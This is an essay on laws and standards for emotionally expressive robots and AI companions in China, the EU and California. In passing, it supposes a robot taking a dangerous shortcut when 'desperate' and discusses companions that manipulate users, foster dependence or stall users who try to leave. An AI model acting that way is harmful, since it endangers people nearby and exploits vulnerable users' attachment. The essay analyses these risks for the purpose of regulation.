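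Suppose the fruit-carrying robot has failed four times to lift a crate, and a measurement inside it shows a state like Claude's "desperate". Nobody has tested this in a working robot, but if the state makes the robot more likely to take a dangerous shortcut, its supervisor needs to know. A warning on her screen that it may be about to do so would be enough. If the robot wept instead, she might notice sooner, but she would also pity it, and nobody has shown that it merits pity. The home robot should use a plain warning too, especially since a lonely owner would be quicker to comfort a weeping robot. If researchers later found that the state hurts, a plain warning would have the same fault as the bland box, and the company would need to give both robots a way to show their suffering.

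## Laws and standards on emotional machines

No law in force requires a robot's expressions to match its feelings, moral status or battery level. Several laws limit what companies can do with emotional machines, but they apply under different conditions. A rule triggered by the display itself would apply to every robot that smiles. Other rules depend on the machine's purpose, whether its user is vulnerable, or whether it is likely to cause harm. A companion robot that cries to stop a child from going to bed could trigger all four kinds of rule, while a drone that looks tired while flying over an empty orchard would trigger only a rule about displays.

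### China's Interim Measures

China has the most detailed rules. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

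The Measures exempt customer service, workplace assistants, education and research, but only if these don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. Coverage depends on the machine's purpose, judged by what it does rather than what its maker calls it, so an office assistant that comforts the same employee every evening could fall under the Measures. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun stress in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) that the target is manipulation through simulated emotion, not emotional expression itself. The government even encourages companies to offer human-like interactive services for childcare and for the company of older people, as Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*.

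Companies must not indulge users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They must not use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. When a user shows signs of dependence, the company must prominently remind them that they are dealing with AI. It must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, so someone who talks to a companion for 110 minutes every morning and every evening would never get this reminder.

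If a user is in extreme distress, the service must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If someone's life is clearly in danger, or they face a major financial loss, the company must step in and contact their guardian or emergency contact. This could save lives, but a robot has to monitor users continually to detect despair. The Measures require companies to protect privacy while doing this but don't explain how. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), researcher Xin Yanyan says regulators still have to work out how to balance users' autonomy against their protection.

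The strictest rule bars companies from offering anyone under 18 a virtual relative or partner. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Companies must also identify minors and give them a special mode with time limits and parental controls. If the Measures apply to robots, they could affect UBTECH's plan to donate customised U1 humanoids to groups including children growing up apart from their parents. A U1 that talked to a ten-year-old in her absent mother's voice, and had her mother's face, would look very much like a virtual relative, which companies may not offer to a child even with a guardian's consent.

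The Measures give older people guidance, prominent warnings and help with problems, but don't ban virtual relatives for them. The Measures would therefore not stop a company from giving a bereaved couple a robot that looks like their son. Separate draft rules on digital humans, which 段 and colleagues also describe, would regulate the use of dead people's likenesses.

董 and 汪 (2026) object in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures identify vulnerable users by age alone. A 45-year-old with a severe mental illness is protected only by the general duties on distress and dependence. The two legal scholars propose assessing users before they can use the most immersive features. This would protect more people, but companies would have to collect sensitive medical information or guess at it from people's behaviour.

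Users can copy or delete their conversations, and companies need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in them. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This rule is well aimed because it also covers the "one more thing" reply that De Freitas's team tested, which a ban on clingy displays would miss. A company that closes its service must warn users in advance if it can, though the Measures set no minimum notice period.

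The fines are small. A serious violation carries a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is less than the price of the cheapest U1, or up to 200,000 yuan if it endangers someone's life or health and does harm. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is probably the stronger deterrent. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that China's two largest AI platforms closed their customised personas on the day the Measures took effect, ten days after announcing the closure. Millions of people had formed relationships with these personas. The rule was meant to protect people from dependence, but it led companies to end the relationships of people who may already have been dependent.

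### Whether the Measures reach robots

The Measures neither mention nor exclude robots. Article 2, in シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers emotional care, companionship and support through "text, images, audio, video" and similar forms. A robot's speech is audio, so a robot that talks to its owner every day and remembers their conversations probably provides a covered service.

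The rules may not cover robots, however. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) released for comment covered "products or services", but the final version covers only services. Many of the duties involve user registration, pop-up windows and checks by app stores, which suit an app better than a robot. It is also unclear what "continuous use" means for a machine that sits in the living room all day. 董 and 汪 want the government to put "products" back and to name AI pets explicitly, which suggests that the current text does not clearly cover them.

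Robot animals are the hardest case. The definition in the final text covers only services that imitate the traits of a "natural person", but the robotic seal Paro imitates a seal. A furry robot that nuzzles its owner and never speaks could create a strong attachment and still fall outside the definition.

### A switch for emotions

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a standard for humanoid robots. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026), it would be mandatory, and UBTECH and two other large manufacturers helped draft it. A humanoid would have to identify itself as a machine whenever it is switched on and get explicit consent before intimate contact. It would also need a one-click off switch for its emotional mode. The ministry is taking comments until 9 December, so the details may change.

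Slashdot's *China Seeks To Regulate Relationships Between Humans and Robots* (2026) quotes a BBC report on China's proposed rules, under which essential safety and companionship functions would have to remain available "without payment barriers". If regulators count ordinary conversation as essential, this could stop a company from making a robot sulk when its owner's subscription ends.

The switch comes closer to regulating the display itself than any of the Interim Measures do. It would give the owner control without banning any expression. But a man with dementia may not know that the switch exists, and if his daughter uses it, he may wonder why his companion has stopped showing affection. The standard would also have to define an emotional mode, because a calm voice, for example, might be part of that mode or just the robot's normal way of speaking.

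The draft covers only humanoids, which leaves out Paro, drones and the furry Familiar. Body shape is a poor guide to the risk of attachment. 段 and colleagues argue that people may project emotions more easily onto an AI without a body, because nothing physical gets in the way. They offer no experiment to support this, but the users who grieved over changes to the Replika app show that a body isn't necessary for attachment.

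### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has no general rule on displaying emotions. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

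A robot that made a widow feel guilty enough to hand over her savings could break this law. One that delayed her bedtime by a minute probably would not, although it would count as manipulation under a test that looks only at how a display influences a choice. The Act's introduction mentions harm that builds up over time, so years of lost sleep might count.

Consumer law can apply even when the harm is smaller. The EU bans sellers from telling customers that the seller's job is at risk unless they buy. A robot that says it will be lonely unless its owner renews a subscription makes a similar appeal to pity. That appeal isn't on the list of practices that are always illegal, but a court could still find it unfair under the general rules.

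Since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, as it is with most robots. The duty would matter more for an android that looks human from across a hotel lobby, or for a rescue drone whose loudspeaker could be carrying a person's voice or an AI's. Even when people know they are dealing with AI, they could still believe that it cares about them.

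The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover machines that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. They do not cover a machine's own expressions. Even a robot that displays no emotion falls under these rules if it judges from workers' faces whether they are unhappy. Since February 2025, the Act has banned such systems in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. A care home's robot might be allowed to read a resident's face if the home tells her, but not to use the same camera to infer her nurse's mood.

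Another EU law, the Machinery Regulation, does mention a machine's own expressions. From January 2027, it will require some machines with learning software to respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are about to do. It gives facial expressions, gestures and words as examples of how a machine might respond. The regulation doesn't discourage emotional displays, but it doesn't require them either, since a robot arm could comply without a face.

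### California

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers AI systems that hold human-like conversations, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. It doesn't require the system to be an app, so a talking companion robot could qualify, but Paro could not because it can't hold a conversation.

董 and 汪 list three exemptions from the law. The first covers bots used only for purposes such as customer service or a business's operations. The second covers video game characters that stick to the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm. The third covers voice assistants in consumer devices that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, so it depends partly on the effect on the user. A kitchen speaker that reads out the weather is exempt, but it may lose the exemption if it tells its owner it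 missed them.

California requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. A 15-year-old who chatted for five hours would get one reminder in California and two in China. An adult would also get two in China but might get none in California.

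Unlike China's Measures, SB 243 does not ban companies from making adults emotionally dependent. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, attributes this to a difference in principle. American laws let people decide how close to get to a machine and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people. California does let injured users sue, which may worry a company more than a fine of less than the price of one robot.

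### Principles and voluntary standards

In 2010, a group that included Bryson drew up principles of robotics at a workshop organised by two British research councils. One principle is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that robots are machines. The principle has no legal force, and it is less clear about robots that deceive people for their own good. A man with dementia who takes Paro for a real seal may be deceived without being exploited, but it isn't clear to him that Paro is a machine.

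The engineering association IEEE published a standard on emulated empathy, IEEE 7014, in 2024. It covers systems that recognise, respond to or simulate emotions, so it applies to a robot's own emotional displays, unlike the EU's rules on emotion recognition. It sets out ethical practices for designing and using these systems in any sector. The standard is voluntary, but a hospital could require a robot supplier to follow it as part of their contract.

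### The same face on three robots

Suppose a company puts the same animated face on a companion robot, a farm drone and a wheeled guard robot in a shopping centre. The face smiles when someone approaches and looks hurt when they turn away. The companion talks to its owner every day, the drone counts fruit without speaking, and the guard answers questions about opening hours.

| | Companion | Farm drone | Guard |
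|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Probably apply | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| China's draft standard | Would apply if humanoid | Would not apply | Would not apply |
| EU ban on manipulation | Applies if significant harm is likely | Same | Same |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Applies unless obvious | Obvious | Obvious |
| California's SB 243 | Probably applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

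The hurt look could influence people in all three places. The companion's owner might cancel a visit to her sister, a fruit picker might spend part of her break keeping the drone company, and a teenager might go on telling the guard about his friends. China's rules on dependence could protect the owner. Privacy law may restrict the guard's recordings, and labour law may guarantee the picker's break, but neither addresses the hurt look, so the teenager and the picker would have little protection from it.

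Even the owner's protection has gaps. The Chinese rule on leaving applies when a user asks the service to stop, for example by voice or keyword. It isn't clear whether the rule applies if she puts on her coat without asking the robot to stop and it looks hurt.

None of these rules requires an emotional display to be accurate. The drone can look exhausted on a full battery unless this creates a danger that safety law covers. The rules also don't limit a guard robot's display of anger unless it amounts to harmful manipulation or an unlawful threat. Most protections for companion users depend on a conversation or an account, which a passer-by doesn't have.

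Some rules help people find out who is responsible for a machine. The United States and the EU require many drones to broadcast an identification signal, but it gives people on the ground a number, not the operator's name. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's draft standard for humanoids would require tamper-proof IDs. People could use such an ID to complain about a robot, but the standard would not require the wheeled guard to have one.

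### Drawing the line by purpose

A rule triggered by every emotional display would impose the same duties on a companion that professes love and a shop robot that apologises for running out of chocolate. 董 and 汪 warn that covering such routine uses would raise companies' costs and take inspectors away from the services most likely to create dependence. Under a rule triggered only by harm, it may be hard to prove that a robot's face caused someone's isolation until the damage is done. A rule based on vulnerability requires the robot to find out who is vulnerable. A robot's purpose is easier to judge before it goes on sale, and is a reasonable guide to how long people will spend with the robot and how attached they may become.

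But a software update can change a robot's purpose. UBTECH already lists both reception work and companionship among the uses of the U1. Suppose a hotel buys a humanoid to check guests in, and a year later the manufacturer adds an evening mode in which the robot chats with lonely long-stay guests. The robot's face and location haven't changed, but it now provides emotional companionship.

Article 22 of China's Measures partly deals with this by requiring a new safety assessment when a company adds human-like interaction functions or when new technology significantly changes the service. California's exemption is also usefully limited to bots used only for the listed business purposes, so a hotel robot that was also used as a companion in the evenings would lose it.

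Gradual changes are harder to catch. The manufacturer might teach a robot receptionist to remember guests' names in March, ask how they slept in June and say it missed them in September. None of these updates alone would turn it into a companion. 董 and 汪 suggest signs that could help detect such a change, such as whether the interaction continues over time, adapts to one person, and goes beyond the task to comfort them. A robot's purpose can also change without an update, for example if a night porter with nobody else to talk to starts confiding in it.

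The company that supplies the language model may not know about any of this. 董 and 汪 would give it lighter duties than the company that serves the user, unless the supplier knows or should know how its customer uses the model. This rule is fair to a supplier whose model runs in both a fruit-counting drone and a companion, but it makes the robot's manufacturer responsible for noticing the change.

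The objection is a good reason not to rely on a robot's stated purpose, but it doesn't show that purpose is the wrong trigger for regulation. Regulators can look at what the robot does now, and they can ban manipulation by every robot, whatever its purpose. They could also require manufacturers to keep a dated record of changes to a robot's lines and expressions, so that an inspector could see when the hotel's robot receptionist began telling guests that it missed them.
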